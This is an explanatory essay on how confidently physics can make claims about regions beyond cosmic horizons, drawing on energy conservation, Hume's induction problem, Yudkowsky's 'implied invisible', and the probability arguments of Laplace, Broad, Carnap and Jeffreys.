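# Unknown physics, universal laws and near-certain claims about distant regions

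## The question and the ideas it rests on

Physicists and cosmologists make many claims about places no one has observed, including some that no one could observe. How confident they can be while physics is unfinished is a question in epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief) and the philosophy of physics. A galaxy 100 billion light years from Earth, for example, is so remote that, on the standard account of cosmic expansion, no signal from it will ever reach us or anyone who sets out from here. Two claims about such a galaxy are that no perpetual motion machine runs there and that there is life there.

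The claim about the machine seems nearly certain and the claim about life does not, although nobody has any observations of the galaxy to support either. A perpetual motion machine here means a device that does work forever without drawing on any supply of energy. It would violate conservation of energy, whatever it was made of. Life breaks no known law, and whether a particular galaxy contains any depends on its planets, its chemistry and probably a good deal of luck. So the laws of nature alone seem to settle the question of the machine, but settling the question of life would require knowledge of the galaxy's history that nobody has.

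That explanation depends heavily on the laws, though, and people worked out the laws from observations in one region of the universe. Physics also has known gaps. For instance, physicists call whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up "dark energy", but nobody knows what it is. There might be an unknown mechanism (an undiscovered force, particle, field or law that could change what happens in some region) that lets the machine run. The argument from humility is that we should not be nearly certain of the claim, because physics we do not know might make it false.

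### Three kinds of distance

We have direct evidence about some distant places because we can see them, though that evidence is old. Light takes time to travel, so a telescope shows them as they were when the light left. According to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *The James Webb Space Telescope has found the most distant galaxy* (2026), the most distant galaxy detected so far is MoM-z14, whose light set out only 280 million years after the Big Bang.

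Other places lie beyond the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts its radius today at 46.4 billion light years. The radius is more than 13.8 billion light years, although the universe is only 13.8 billion years old, because space expanded while the light travelled. Cosmologists use the word "horizon" for a limit set by how far signals can travel. Ellis (2008), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, distinguishes the particle horizon, which bounds all the matter that can have affected us so far, from the slightly nearer visual horizon, which bounds what we can see. The two differ because the universe was opaque for about its first 380,000 years. Neither is a physical edge, and Ord reports that cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue much the same outside. Their working assumption,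 the cosmological principle, is that on large scales the universe is alike at every place and in every direction.

Then there are places beyond the event horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never affect us, because of accelerating expansion. Its present radius is 16.5 billion light years. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) gives the standard formula, in units where light travels at speed 1:

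$$R_E = a(t)\int_t^{\infty}\frac{dt'}{a(t')}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the scale factor, the size of cosmic distances at time $t$ compared with today. The integral gives the total distance light can still travel, with each stretch rescaled to its present-day size. In the standard model, cosmic distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Light will then cover half as much rescaled distance in each doubling period as in the one before, so the total is finite, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. If the universe expanded forever without accelerating, the total would grow without limit and there would be no event horizon.

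The event horizon lies well inside the observable universe because it limits which present events we can ever see, whereas the observable universe includes regions we see by light that left long ago. Davis and Lineweaver (2003), in *Expanding Confusion*, calculated that galaxies at a redshift of about 1.8 are crossing the event horizon now (redshift measures how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), and that many galaxies beyond it remain visible by their old light. The galaxy MoM-z14, at redshift 14.44, is far beyond the horizon. For a galaxy about 31 billion light years away, Ord calculates that observers who stayed on Earth for ever would see only the first 4.1 billion years of its history.

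Ord's figures for the main boundaries, all centred on Earth, are these:

| Boundary | Radius in billions of light years | What lies outside |
|---|---|---|
| Event horizon | 16.5 | Places whose present events will never affect Earth |
| Visual horizon | 45 | Places from which no light has reached us |
| Edge of the observable universe | 46.4 | Places from which no signal of any kind has had time to arrive |
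| Eventual limit for observers on Earth | 62.9 | Places that nobody who stays here will ever see |
| Eventual limit for travellers from Earth | 79.4 | Places that nobody who starts from here could ever see |

*The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives nearly the same values, 46.2 and 62.9, for the present and eventual limits of what Earth can observe. The galaxy with the supposed machine lies outside every boundary in the table. For testing a theory today, the visual horizon matters most, and *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) even calls event horizons irrelevant to observational cosmology. They matter here because events beyond them will never become observable, however long we wait. We can no more check a claim about what MoM-z14 is doing now than a claim about the galaxy at 100 billion light years, even though astronomers have a picture only of MoM-z14.

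All these sizes assume that dark energy keeps a constant density, which is now in some doubt. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) reports that recent galaxy surveys, combined with other data, favour dark energy that has weakened lately. In one model that fits the data, the expansion would probably stop and turn into collapse. The figure of 16.5 billion light years would then be wrong, and so would the reason given for an event horizon. The size of the particle horizon is less uncertain because it depends on the past expansion, which astronomers can measure.

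### Laws, boundary conditions and probability

A universal law is a law of nature that holds at every place and time, without exception. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell described belief in the uniformity of nature as the belief that everything that happens is an instance of such a law. A local exception is a supposed place or time where a law fails, even though it holds everywhere we have looked. If conservation of energy is a universal law, it holds in the remote galaxy too, so logic alone rules out the machine there. The weaker claim that energy is conserved everywhere within 45 billion light years implies nothing about that galaxy.

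Ord points out that dark energy of constant density does not thin out as space expands, so the total in a growing volume increases. The local form of energy conservation still rules out the machine, because the energy in a region small enough to hold a machine changes only by what flows in or out.

Most predictions need boundary conditions, the facts about how matter is arranged, as well as laws. In Ellis's account, the standard cosmological equations fix a unique history for a universe only once someone supplies the present rate of expansion, the density of each kind of matter and the strength of any cosmological constant (the simplest form of dark energy). With no cosmological constant, for example, a universe above a certain critical density eventually collapses and one below it expands for ever, though both obey the same equations. The claim about life depends on boundary conditions in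 a much messier way. Ord's list of what would help in estimating the chance of a spacefaring civilisation includes how life began on Earth, how common planets are and how long stars last, none of which concerns undiscovered forces.

Conditional probability makes the contrast exact. It is the probability of a claim on the assumption that something else, such as a theory, is true:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

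Write $N$ for "no machine runs there" and $L$ for "conservation of energy is a universal law". Then $P(N \mid L) = 1$. The probability of life given $L$ could be almost anything. But $P(N \mid L)$ is not yet $P(N)$, the probability that there is no machine, full stop. For that, both possibilities have to go into the sum:

$$P(N) = P(N \mid L)\,P(L) + P(N \mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L)$$

All the doubt about the machine comes from the second term, which depends on how likely the law is to fail somewhere and, if it does, how likely this particular galaxy is to contain such a machine. The argument from humility is about those two probabilities. How probable a law should be before any evidence comes in is a separate problem.

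Gialamas gives a 93.8% probability that the dark energy field in the model just mentioned has the kind of minimum that leads to collapse. That figure is conditional on the model, the chosen data and the starting assumptions about the model's parameters, so it is not the probability that the universe will collapse. The single best-fitting version of the model falls in the other 6.2%.

A claim with probability 1 can still be false. Imagine throwing a dart with a perfectly sharp tip at a board 20 centimetres in radius, so that it is equally likely to land in any two regions of equal area. The probability that it lands within a distance $r$ of the exact centre is $r^2/R^2$, where $R$ is the radius of the board. For one millimetre that is 1 in 40,000, and for a thousandth of a millimetre 1 in 40 billion. The probability goes to zero as $r$ does, so the exact centre has probability zero, and by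 the same reasoning so does every other point. Yet the dart lands at one of these points, so the claim that it would miss that point was false even though it had probability 1 before the throw.

"The dart misses the exact centre" is therefore a probability-one claim. A theory assigns it probability exactly 1, but it could still be false. A logically necessary claim, such as "the dart hits the exact centre or it doesn't", cannot be false, because denying it is a contradiction. Certainty is a state of the person who holds a belief. A player can agree that the theory assigns probability 1 to a miss and still be unsure, because real darts have blunt tips and do not land evenly.

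If the universal law holds, we can be more certain that the machine is absent than that the dart misses, because the machine would contradict the law. But the law itself could be false without contradiction. In *Some Epistemic Questions of Cosmology*, Grujić (2007) observes that nobody has ever found energy conservation violated in ordinary circumstances, but also that Fred Hoyle and Jayant Narlikar built a cosmological model that gave it up, with new matter appearing as the universe expands. Their model was not contradictory, but, as Ellis recounts, the steady-state picture behind it conflicted with counts of radio sources, which showed that the universe has changed over time.

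### Hume's problem and Newton's rule

If logic does not guarantee the law, experience has to support it, and our experience comes from our own region. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume asked why experience should extend "to future times, and to other objects" that may only look similar. Later discussion has mostly been about the future, with tomorrow's sunrise as the stock example, but the question applies equally to other places.

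Hume argues that any inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes that nature is uniform, meaning that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and that neither pure reasoning nor experience can prove this assumption. Pure reasoning can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny, and there is no contradiction in the course of nature changing. Hume imagines, for example, something that falls from the clouds like snow and burns like fire. An argument from experience, that nature will go on being uniform because it has been so far, already relies on the principle it is meant to support. Hume calls this "evidently going in a circle".

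Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's argument about induction premise by premise and sorts the replies by the premise they reject. Immanuel Kant held that reason can establish some substantive truths about the world without observation. Other philosophers, including David Armstrong, argue that a law is the best explanation of the regularities people observe, and that inferring the best explanation is part of being rational. Some readers think Hume meant only to show that habit rather than reasoning drives induction, not that induction is unjustified. No reply has won general agreement.

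To show that a change in nature is at least intelligible, Hume also supposes that all the trees flourish in December and January and decay in May and June. Trees in much of the southern hemisphere do roughly that. Someone who had watched trees only in Scotland, and who took the Scottish calendar for a law, would have been wrong about Australia. The same physics holds in both places, but the tilt of the Earth's axis gives the two hemispheres opposite seasons. So even if nature is uniform, we still have the practical problem of telling which observed regularities are universal laws and which reflect local boundary conditions.

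Isaac Newton's third rule of reasoning is a working scientist's answer to that problem. Under the rule, as given in the English text of Newton's *Principia*, Book III, scientists should treat a quality as belonging to "all bodies whatsoever" if it does not vary in degree and belongs to every body within reach of experiment. A draft from the 1690s, reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*, mentions the laws of bodies as well as their properties. Newton's most important use of the rule was for gravity. Bodies near the Earth fall towards it, the sea responds to the Moon, the planets attract one another and comets respond to the Sun, so by the rule all bodies attract one another. Newton thought this case stronger than the one for impenetrability, because astronomers could see bodies in the heavens gravitate but nobody had tested whether they are impenetrable.

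The rule is still circular in Hume's sense, because it assumes that nature is, as Newton puts it, simple and "always consonant to itself". But it adds a test for which regularities to extend, and the Scottish calendar would fail that test once someone sailed south. Under the fourth rule, scientists should treat a well-supported general proposition as true or very nearly true, despite any contrary hypotheses people can imagine, until new phenomena make it more accurate or reveal exceptions. Cosmologists still work this way. Ellis writes that cosmology proceeds by assuming the same laws everywhere. Grujić calls the universality of the fundamental constants a postulate by necessity, but adds that postulates are the weak points of any theory.

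### The narrower worry

If Hume's problem is a reason for doubt, it is a reason to doubt everything unobserved to the same degree. It counts as much against the claim that the next slice of bread will nourish as against the claim that no perpetual motion machine runs 100 billion light years away, so it gives no reason to be more cautious about distant regions. Hume did not recommend living by such doubt, and wrote that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

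The argument from humility raises a different kind of doubt, one that relies on induction. Its defenders accept that experience teaches us about unobserved cases, but say it also teaches that physicists keep finding forces and particles their predecessors had not suspected, often by looking at conditions nobody had examined before. They infer that more such discoveries remain to be made, and that some might matter in regions we cannot see. This inference can be criticized like any other inductive argument. One can ask how often new physics has overturned a claim of the kind in question, or what an undiscovered field would have to be like to act in those regions and leave no trace here.

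Undiscovered physics would threaten the claim about the machine only if it broke energy conservation or showed that the law, thought to be universal, holds only in some regions. A new particle that conserves energy, as every known particle does, would not affect the claim, though it might conceivably bear on the chemistry of life. Under Newton's fourth rule, scientists should set aside the possibility that energy conservation fails until some phenomenon supports it. The defender of humility answers that no phenomenon could ever do so for a galaxy outside every horizon.

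## What a law of nature implies about places no one can observe

The galaxy 100 billion light years away has always been out of reach, but something that starts here can also pass out of reach. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines sending a photon, a single particle of light, into one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies, where it will probably never hit anything. Because cosmic expansion is accelerating, at some point the photon becomes unable to ever affect anyone on Earth again. Even if aliens caught it and set off to tell us, they would never arrive. Should we think the photon disappears at that moment?

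The most that light leaving now can ever cover is 16.5 billion light years, the event horizon's present radius. For a mirror to send the photon back, the outward and return trips must both fit into that total, so the mirror can be at most about 8.25 billion light years away. The photon will pass that point in roughly 12 billion years. From then on, the claim that the photon still exists has no experimental consequences, as Yudkowsky puts it in a later essay, *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012).

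Yudkowsky answers that the photon does not disappear when it passes the point of no return, because that would violate conservation of energy. Nothing happens to the photon there that could explain a disappearance. The location of the point depends on where Earth is, and people in another galaxy would put it somewhere else.

The photon loses energy as space expands, so applying conservation of energy here takes some care. *Energy Is Not Conserved* (Carroll, 2010) explains that the number of photons in a given group stays the same while the energy of each one falls, so the total energy falls too. After about 120 billion years, when cosmic distances have doubled ten times, the photon will have about a thousandth of its original energy. Physicists disagree about how to describe this loss. Tamara Davis argued in Scientific American that, properly interpreted, individual photons keep their energy,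 and the University of Illinois' *Where Does Energy go in Cosmic Redshift?* (2016) mentions a view on which a change in gravitational energy makes up the difference. But the photon does not suddenly disappear on any of these accounts, and the local form of energy conservation rules out such a disappearance, just as it rules out the machine.

### Implied and additional invisibles

Yudkowsky argues that people don't need a separate opinion about whether a photon still exists once no one can observe it. They believe a small set of equations, tested against a huge range of observations, and those equations imply that the photon still exists. He calls this belief in the implied invisible. He at first thought that people should believe in the photon because its continued existence is simpler than its disappearance, but he decided this was not quite right.

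Belief in the additional invisible is belief in an unseen event or law that the tested laws do not imply. Yudkowsky's examples include the Flying Spaghetti Monster eating the photon, perhaps only once, and the photon hitting a speck of dust when nobody has reason to think it did. Someone who thought that photons in general vanish beyond the horizon would be adding an unseen law.

Some additional invisibles are true, since some photons do hit dust. Yudkowsky advises leaving their prior probability (the probability before any specific evidence) unchanged. If what astronomers know about dust in the void implies a one in a hundred chance of a collision, that is the right figure for this photon too, and it would be a mistake to raise it without evidence.

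In Yudkowsky's other case, the belief affects a decision. People could launch a ship at nearly the speed of light towards a supercluster so remote that the settlers could never get a message back after they arrive. Anyone who cares about the settlers has to decide whether the ship is worth launching. Launching it would kill the crew if the ship would cease to exist on the way, but if the laws of nature still hold out there, the settlers might have descendants for billions of years.

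The laws, including conservation of energy, imply only that the ship will not vanish for no reason, so fear of that is a bad reason to refuse the launch. The ship could still be destroyed by dust. At 99% of the speed of light, a one-milligram grain would hit it with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT. The settlers also need a working engine and somewhere to live when they arrive. Given these risks, a sponsor might reasonably put the chance of a thriving colony at a few per cent and still think the launch worthwhile, or think the money better spent at home.

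### How much certainty carries over

The step from a law to one of its consequences follows a simple rule of probability. If a law $L$ entails a claim $C$, then $C$ is true in every possible situation in which $L$ is true, and perhaps in some others. So

$$P(C) \ge P(L).$$

Someone who is 99.9% confident that the law holds everywhere should be at least 99.9% confident of what it implies about any one place. They can be more confident than that, because if the law does fail, it might fail only elsewhere.

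Confidence in a law without exceptions extends to all the places no one can observe. In *Universal Law* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the speed-of-light limit an 80% chance of lasting another hundred thousand years as an accepted law. He means an 80% chance that nothing anywhere ever breaks the limit, not that it holds 80% of the time. If each of twenty unobserved galaxies had an independent 80% chance of obeying the limit, the chance that all twenty did would be only about 1%. But if the law is true, it holds in all of them, so the chance is at least 80%, no matter how many galaxies are added.

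Most claims need further premises, and these do lower it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the general result, which the philosopher Ernest Adams used to study how doubt passes from premises to conclusions. Call the uncertainty of a statement 1 minus its probability. Then the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

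$$1 - P(C) \le \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(A_i)\bigr)$$

where the $A_i$ are the premises. With three premises that each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 3/11, and a fourth premise like them raises the limit to 4/11. The conclusion may still be more probable than this limit guarantees.

The conservation law alone implies that the photon has not vanished without cause. To conclude that it is still travelling, we must also assume that nothing has been in its way. If the law has a probability of 99.9% and a clear path has a probability of 90%, the second claim is guaranteed only to be at least 89.9% probable. Whatever the numbers, it cannot be more probable than the first, because a photon that is still travelling has not vanished.

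The philosopher Carl Hempel called premises of this kind provisos and pointed out their role in predictions about the planets. Newton's theory yields a planet's path only if one adds a premise the theory does not supply, that no forces act on the planet except the gravity of the other bodies in the system. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, stress that the proviso is part of the prediction and does not qualify the law. Einstein's equation for gravity, for instance, contains no clause such as "unless something interferes". The economist Lionel Robbins similarly wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ceteris Paribus Laws*, that nobody would think the laws of mechanics false because an earthquake interrupted an experiment.

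Many useful generalizations outside fundamental physics do need such a clause. A heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature unless someone is hammering on its ends, and nobody could list everything else that might interfere. Earman and Roberts claim that the world has exceptionless laws if a typical theory of fundamental physics is true, but they do not claim to know that such laws exist.

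Unlike the claim about the machine, some predictions assume that no other forces are acting, and an unknown mechanism could easily make them wrong. For example, if an undiscovered force acted in the remote galaxy, planets there might not follow the orbits calculated from Newton's or Einstein's theory.

### Sorting claims by the premises they need

Claims about a remote galaxy therefore differ a good deal in how much anyone has to know about it. These examples start with claims that need only a law:

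| Claim about the galaxy | What it needs | How firm it is if the laws hold |
|---|---|---|
| No machine there creates energy | Conservation of energy | Certain |
| No machine there does work by cooling water and changing nothing else | The laws of motion, and an ordinary arrangement of molecules | Nearly certain |
| It contains no gold sphere a mile wide | Knowledge of how gold collects into lumps there | Very likely |
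| It contains life | Knowledge of its planets, their chemistry and their history | Unclear |

If a law alone rules something out, it does so for every design. In *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls a man who thought his system of wheels and gears would produce thrust without pushing on anything, and had a spreadsheet meant to prove it. Classical mechanics rules out such a drive, so a critic can know without seeing the spreadsheet that any calculation that obeys classical mechanics and shows the drive working must contain a mistake.

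The machine that takes heat from warm water, turns all of it into work and leaves ice behind is another sort of perpetual motion machine. It conserves energy, and the laws governing the individual molecules allow it. But it would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which is that entropy does not fall in an isolated system. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what we can see. The second law is a matter of probability. If ten gas molecules move about a box at random, the chance of finding them all in the left half is 1 in 1,024. For a hundred molecules, it is about 1 in $10^{30}$.

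For the machine, suppose that a tank of water at 300 kelvin, a warm room's temperature, gives up one joule of heat, and that the machine uses all of it to lift an apple by one metre. The entropy falls by the heat divided by the temperature:

$$\Delta S = \frac{1\ \text{J}}{300\ \text{K}} \approx 0.0033\ \text{J/K}$$

The chance of a spontaneous fall of that size is roughly $e^{-\Delta S/k}$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. The exponent is about $-2.4 \times 10^{20}$, so the chance is about 1 in $10^{10^{20}}$, a number with a hundred billion billion zeros. The chance would remain negligible even after a vast number of attempts. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms and is about $10^{61}$ Planck times old (the Planck time is the shortest interval that usually has a meaning in physics). One attempt per atom in every Planck time would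 make about $10^{141}$ attempts, which would remove only 141 of those zeros.

The calculation assumes that the molecules in the tank are in an ordinary arrangement. Some extremely rare arrangements would make the water freeze and lift the apple without breaking any law of motion. Similarly, a broken egg would reassemble if something exactly reversed the motion of every molecule involved in the break, including those in the floor and the air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* reports that some philosophers count the general increase of entropy as a regularity determined by initial conditions. Extending the second law to the remote galaxy therefore requires assuming that matter there also began in a state of low entropy, and not in one of the rare arrangements that would make entropy fall. Cosmologists have good reasons to assume this, but it does not follow from the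 laws of motion.

Claims about what exists in a place can look much like laws. The Stanford entry compares "all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter" with the same statement about uranium. Both are probably true everywhere. But a large enough mass of uranium sets off a nuclear chain reaction, so the uranium statement arguably follows from physics, whereas the gold statement is true only because no person or natural process has gathered that much gold into one ball. The uranium argument works for uranium-235, but pure uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction, so the absence of a mile-wide ball of uranium-238 is as accidental as the absence of a gold one.

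Some claims about what exists in distant regions are nearly certain. A remote galaxy almost certainly contains hydrogen, because hydrogen is the most common element wherever astronomers look and the early universe seems to have produced it everywhere. That confidence rests on evidence about boundary conditions, and it would remain justified even if energy conservation sometimes failed.

### Whether such claims mean anything

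Some philosophers would have objected much earlier, to the claim that the photon exists at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains verificationism as the view that a statement is cognitively meaningful only if it can in principle be verified. Nobody on Earth can verify anything about the photon once it is out of reach.

Whether the claim "the photon exists" is meaningful depends largely on what "in principle" means. If it means that the laws of nature must let us make the check, then the claim is meaningful for about 12 billion years after launch and meaningless afterward, although the words describe the same sort of situation throughout. That standard also casts doubt on whether the laws themselves are meaningful, since nobody could check every place they cover. If "in principle" means only that we can describe an observation that would settle the matter, the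 claim easily qualifies as meaningful, because somebody out in the void could catch the photon.

A verificationist could also accept what follows from tested generalizations. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky gives the example of a chocolate cake that forms by chance in the centre of the Sun and vanishes almost at once. He considers the claim that this happened on a particular day in 2003 meaningful and false, though untestable. A contributor to the discussion *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I* replied that positivism, the movement behind verificationism, allows this judgement, because we can test whether cakes often appear spontaneously, and if they rarely do, one is unlikely to have appeared in the Sun.

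In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky proposes that a statement is about our universe if we can reach its subject by following causes and effects, forwards or backwards. Someone who saw the colony ship in its shipyard can refer to it after it has crossed the horizon. The proposal is harder to apply to the galaxy 100 billion light years away, because nobody has seen anything that led to it. That distance is more than twice the radius of the observable universe, so no past event has affected both that galaxy and us, leaving aside a possible burst of very rapid expansion at the start. The path would have to go back to an event that affected both Earth and a galaxy halfway, forward to the halfway galaxy, back to an event that affected both it and the distant galaxy, and forward again.

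A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* argued that existence is a relation between things, not a property a thing has by itself. On this view, the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky when it can no longer interact with him, and whether it exists relative to anything else is irrelevant. If "does not exist relative to Earth" means only "cannot affect Earth", nobody disputes it. If it means more, the colony ship is a problem for the view. Another commenter asked whether people on board should worry that Earth will blip out of existence behind them. Earth and the ship would be equally out of each other's reach, and the people on board would have no reason to think they had done anything but travel. The relation also seems to be the wrong thing to care about. A third commenter imagined a person suffering in a sealed box that will later destroy all trace of what happened. Most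 people would want to prevent that suffering even though nobody outside will ever interact with it.

### Whether a law can count against its own exceptions

The commenter who called existence a relation also objected to citing conservation of energy as evidence that the photon does not disappear. People accept the law because experiments have always agreed with it. If a photon did vanish, the law would be false, so this argument seems to assume its conclusion.

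The inequality above allows for the possibility that the law is false, so it does not treat the law as proof. A photon that vanished without cause would refute the law, so the probability of that happening can be no higher than the probability that the law is false. Someone who thinks the law is 99.9% likely to be true, on evidence that has nothing to do with this photon, cannot consistently give the disappearance a probability above 0.1%. They can lower their confidence in the law, but they need a reason beyond the mere description of an exception.

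Astronomers have, in one respect, tested the law beyond a horizon. Horizons work in both directions, so on the standard account Earth now lies far outside the event horizon of MoM-z14, the distant galaxy whose old light the James Webb telescope detected. Nothing we do with that light can ever affect the galaxy. To anyone living there, the light would be out of reach, like Yudkowsky's photon, but we know it still exists because telescopes here collect it. Anyone who makes an exception for the photon would therefore have to apply it to light leaving Earth but not to light arriving.

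According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, the two main schools of thought about laws agree that a law holds at every time and place and contains no proper names. This makes it harder to say, as a commenter on *Universal Law* did, that a law with an exception is simply another law. It is logically possible to write a new law that includes the exception, but "Photons never vanish, except those that leave Earth and pass out of its reach" fails the test. The test is open to dispute, because Galileo's law that bodies on Earth fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared names a planet. However, Galileo's law follows from the general theory of gravity once one adds the Earth's mass and size, while nobody has a general theory from which the exception for Earth's photons would follow.

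*Universal Law* and a reply in its comments note that when physicists have had to give up a law, they have not replaced it with the old law plus an exception. Newton's theory of gravity gave slightly the wrong orbit for Mercury, and general relativity replaced it with one set of equations for every planet, with Newton's results as an approximation where gravity is weak and speeds are low. Someone who expects conservation of energy to be replaced in the same way therefore has little reason to expect it to fail in just one galaxy. If "conservation everywhere except there" counts as a law, it agrees with every observation so far, so the case against it has to rest on its low prior probability. That probability is low because the law includes an exception that no evidence supports.

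## How evidence can make a universal law probable

Confidence in what a law implies about a remote galaxy can only be as well founded as confidence in the law. One of the oldest mathematical treatments of reasoning from repeated tests assigns every universal law a probability of zero, however many tests it passes. That includes conservation of energy, even though it has passed every one of a vast number of tests, which looks like an excellent reason to think it holds everywhere.

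### Laplace's rule of succession

The treatment comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that every test of a law has the same unknown chance $p$ of conforming to it, that the tests are independent once $p$ is fixed, and that before the first test all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For a known $p$, the chance that $n$ tests in a row conform is $p^n$. Averaging over all the values of $p$ gives

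$$P(n \text{ conform}) = \int_0^1 p^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The same calculation for $n+1$ tests gives $1/(n+2)$. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that the next test conforms, given that the first $n$ did, is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Laplace applied this rule, the rule of succession, to the sunrise in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). The rule uses only the number of past sunrises. Five thousand years of history, or 1,826,213 days, give odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the Sun will rise tomorrow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the example "controversial and perhaps regretful", but Laplace added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

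It is much less reassuring about long runs. The chance that the next $N$ tests all conform is

$$\frac{1/(n+N+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+N+1}.$$

After a million successful tests, the next one has a 99.9999% chance of conforming. But the chance that the next million all conform is about a half, and for the next billion it is about 1 in 1,000. This chance approaches zero as the number of further tests grows without limit. A universal law covers every case, so if there are infinitely many cases, its probability is zero.

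The law had probability zero before any testing began. A law without exceptions requires $p$ to be exactly 1, and if all values of $p$ are equally likely, any exact value has probability zero, just as a dart has probability zero of hitting the exact centre of the dartboard.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who noticed the problem in 1847. He calculated that, under the rule of succession, the odds after 100 conforming cases are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all conforming. He argued that the rule gives only a minimum probability, because it leaves out everything people know apart from the count. They already believe from long experience that uniform laws govern nature, so a single instance of something new can persuade them as much as many instances would otherwise.

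### Broad's bag and Carnap's bridge

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1918) argued in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability* that the problem was deeper, because the laws of probability cannot by themselves justify the confidence people have in well-established laws of nature. Suppose someone draws $m$ counters from a bag of $n$ without replacement, and all of them are white. If every possible number of white counters was equally likely at the start, the next counter is white with probability $(m+1)/(m+2)$, as in Laplace's rule. But the probability that the whole bag is white is only $(m+1)/(n+1)$, which stays small until a good part of the bag has been drawn. People have seen only a tiny fraction of all past, present and future crows, so by this calculation the law that all crows are black is very improbable.

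Broad then added a complication that fits distant galaxies fairly well. People observe crows only in some regions of space, so the bag should have a partition that nobody can reach past. Suppose the bag holds 1,000 counters, half of them behind the partition, and someone draws all 500 within reach and finds them white. If those 500 had come from all over the bag, the chance that the rest are white would be 501/1,001, or about a half. For the partitioned bag, Broad's formula gives at most 1/501, because it treats the hidden half as a new bag that nobody knows anything about.

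That is a strong assumption. Anyone who thinks a single process filled both halves will expect the hidden counters to resemble the visible ones. Broad argued that this expectation is a belief about the world and does not come from probability theory.

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to build a logic that would fix how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. For a world of $N$ objects and a single property, his method gives equal prior probability to every possible number of objects with the property, from 0 to $N$. After $s$ objects have been observed and all have the property, the law that all $N$ have it has probability $(s+1)/(N+1)$, or zero in an infinite universe, as Broad had also found.

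Carnap admitted that giving laws zero probability might seem astonishing, since scientists often speak of well-confirmed laws, but he thought scientists could do without probable laws. An engineer who calls the laws of mechanics reliable is betting that this bridge, or any bridge in the next thousand years, will not be an exception, rather than that the laws have no exceptions anywhere in space and time. Carnap called the probability that a new case conforms to a law the law's "instance confirmation", which can be close to 1 even when the probability of the law is zero.

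Near-certainty about even one galaxy requires the law itself to be probable, because a galaxy contains so many cases. A galaxy like the Milky Way has roughly $10^{68}$ atoms, and if each of them has to obey the law just once, Laplace's formula with a million past tests gives a chance of about 1 in $10^{62}$ that they all do. The bridge has the same problem if each of its atoms counts as a case, and nothing in Carnap's argument settles what a case is.

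### A prior probability for the law itself

The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys soon took up Broad's problem in *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919). They pointed out that "all crows are black" is a poor test case, because nobody is surprised by the occasional albino and people really infer only that exceptions are rare. But they agreed with Broad that experience alone cannot make a law probable if it is supposed to hold in every instance, and wrote that "some further datum is required". In their extreme example, someone who is already sure that either Einstein's or Ludwik Silberstein's version of general relativity is true needs only one fact that contradicts Silberstein's to conclude that Einstein's holds in every case. One fact is enough because the person already believed that one of the two universal laws was true.

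Their general solution, in a 1921 paper, was to give the law its own prior probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces how this idea became a standard method in statistics. It also quotes Jeffreys, who later called Broad's result preposterous because, on that reasoning, nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees will always bear apples.

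Let $L$ be the claim that the law holds without exception, and give it a prior probability $q$. If $L$ is false, keep Laplace's assumption that every value of $p$ is equally likely. A run of $n$ conforming tests has probability 1 if $L$ is true and $1/(n+1)$ if it is false, so

$$P(L \mid n \text{ conform}) = \frac{q}{q + \dfrac{1-q}{n+1}}.$$

Take a sceptic who starts with $q = 0.01$ and then sees a million conforming tests. The second term in the denominator is 0.99 divided by 1,000,001, or about 0.00000099, and the law's probability comes out at

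$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.00000099} \approx 0.9999.$$

If the law is true, the next $N$ tests will all conform, so the chance that they do is now at least 0.9999, whether $N$ is a dozen or the number of atoms in a galaxy. The prior also matters for short runs. After ten conforming cases, Laplace's rule gives only an even chance that the next eleven conform. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that a prior of one half for the law raises this chance to 23/24.

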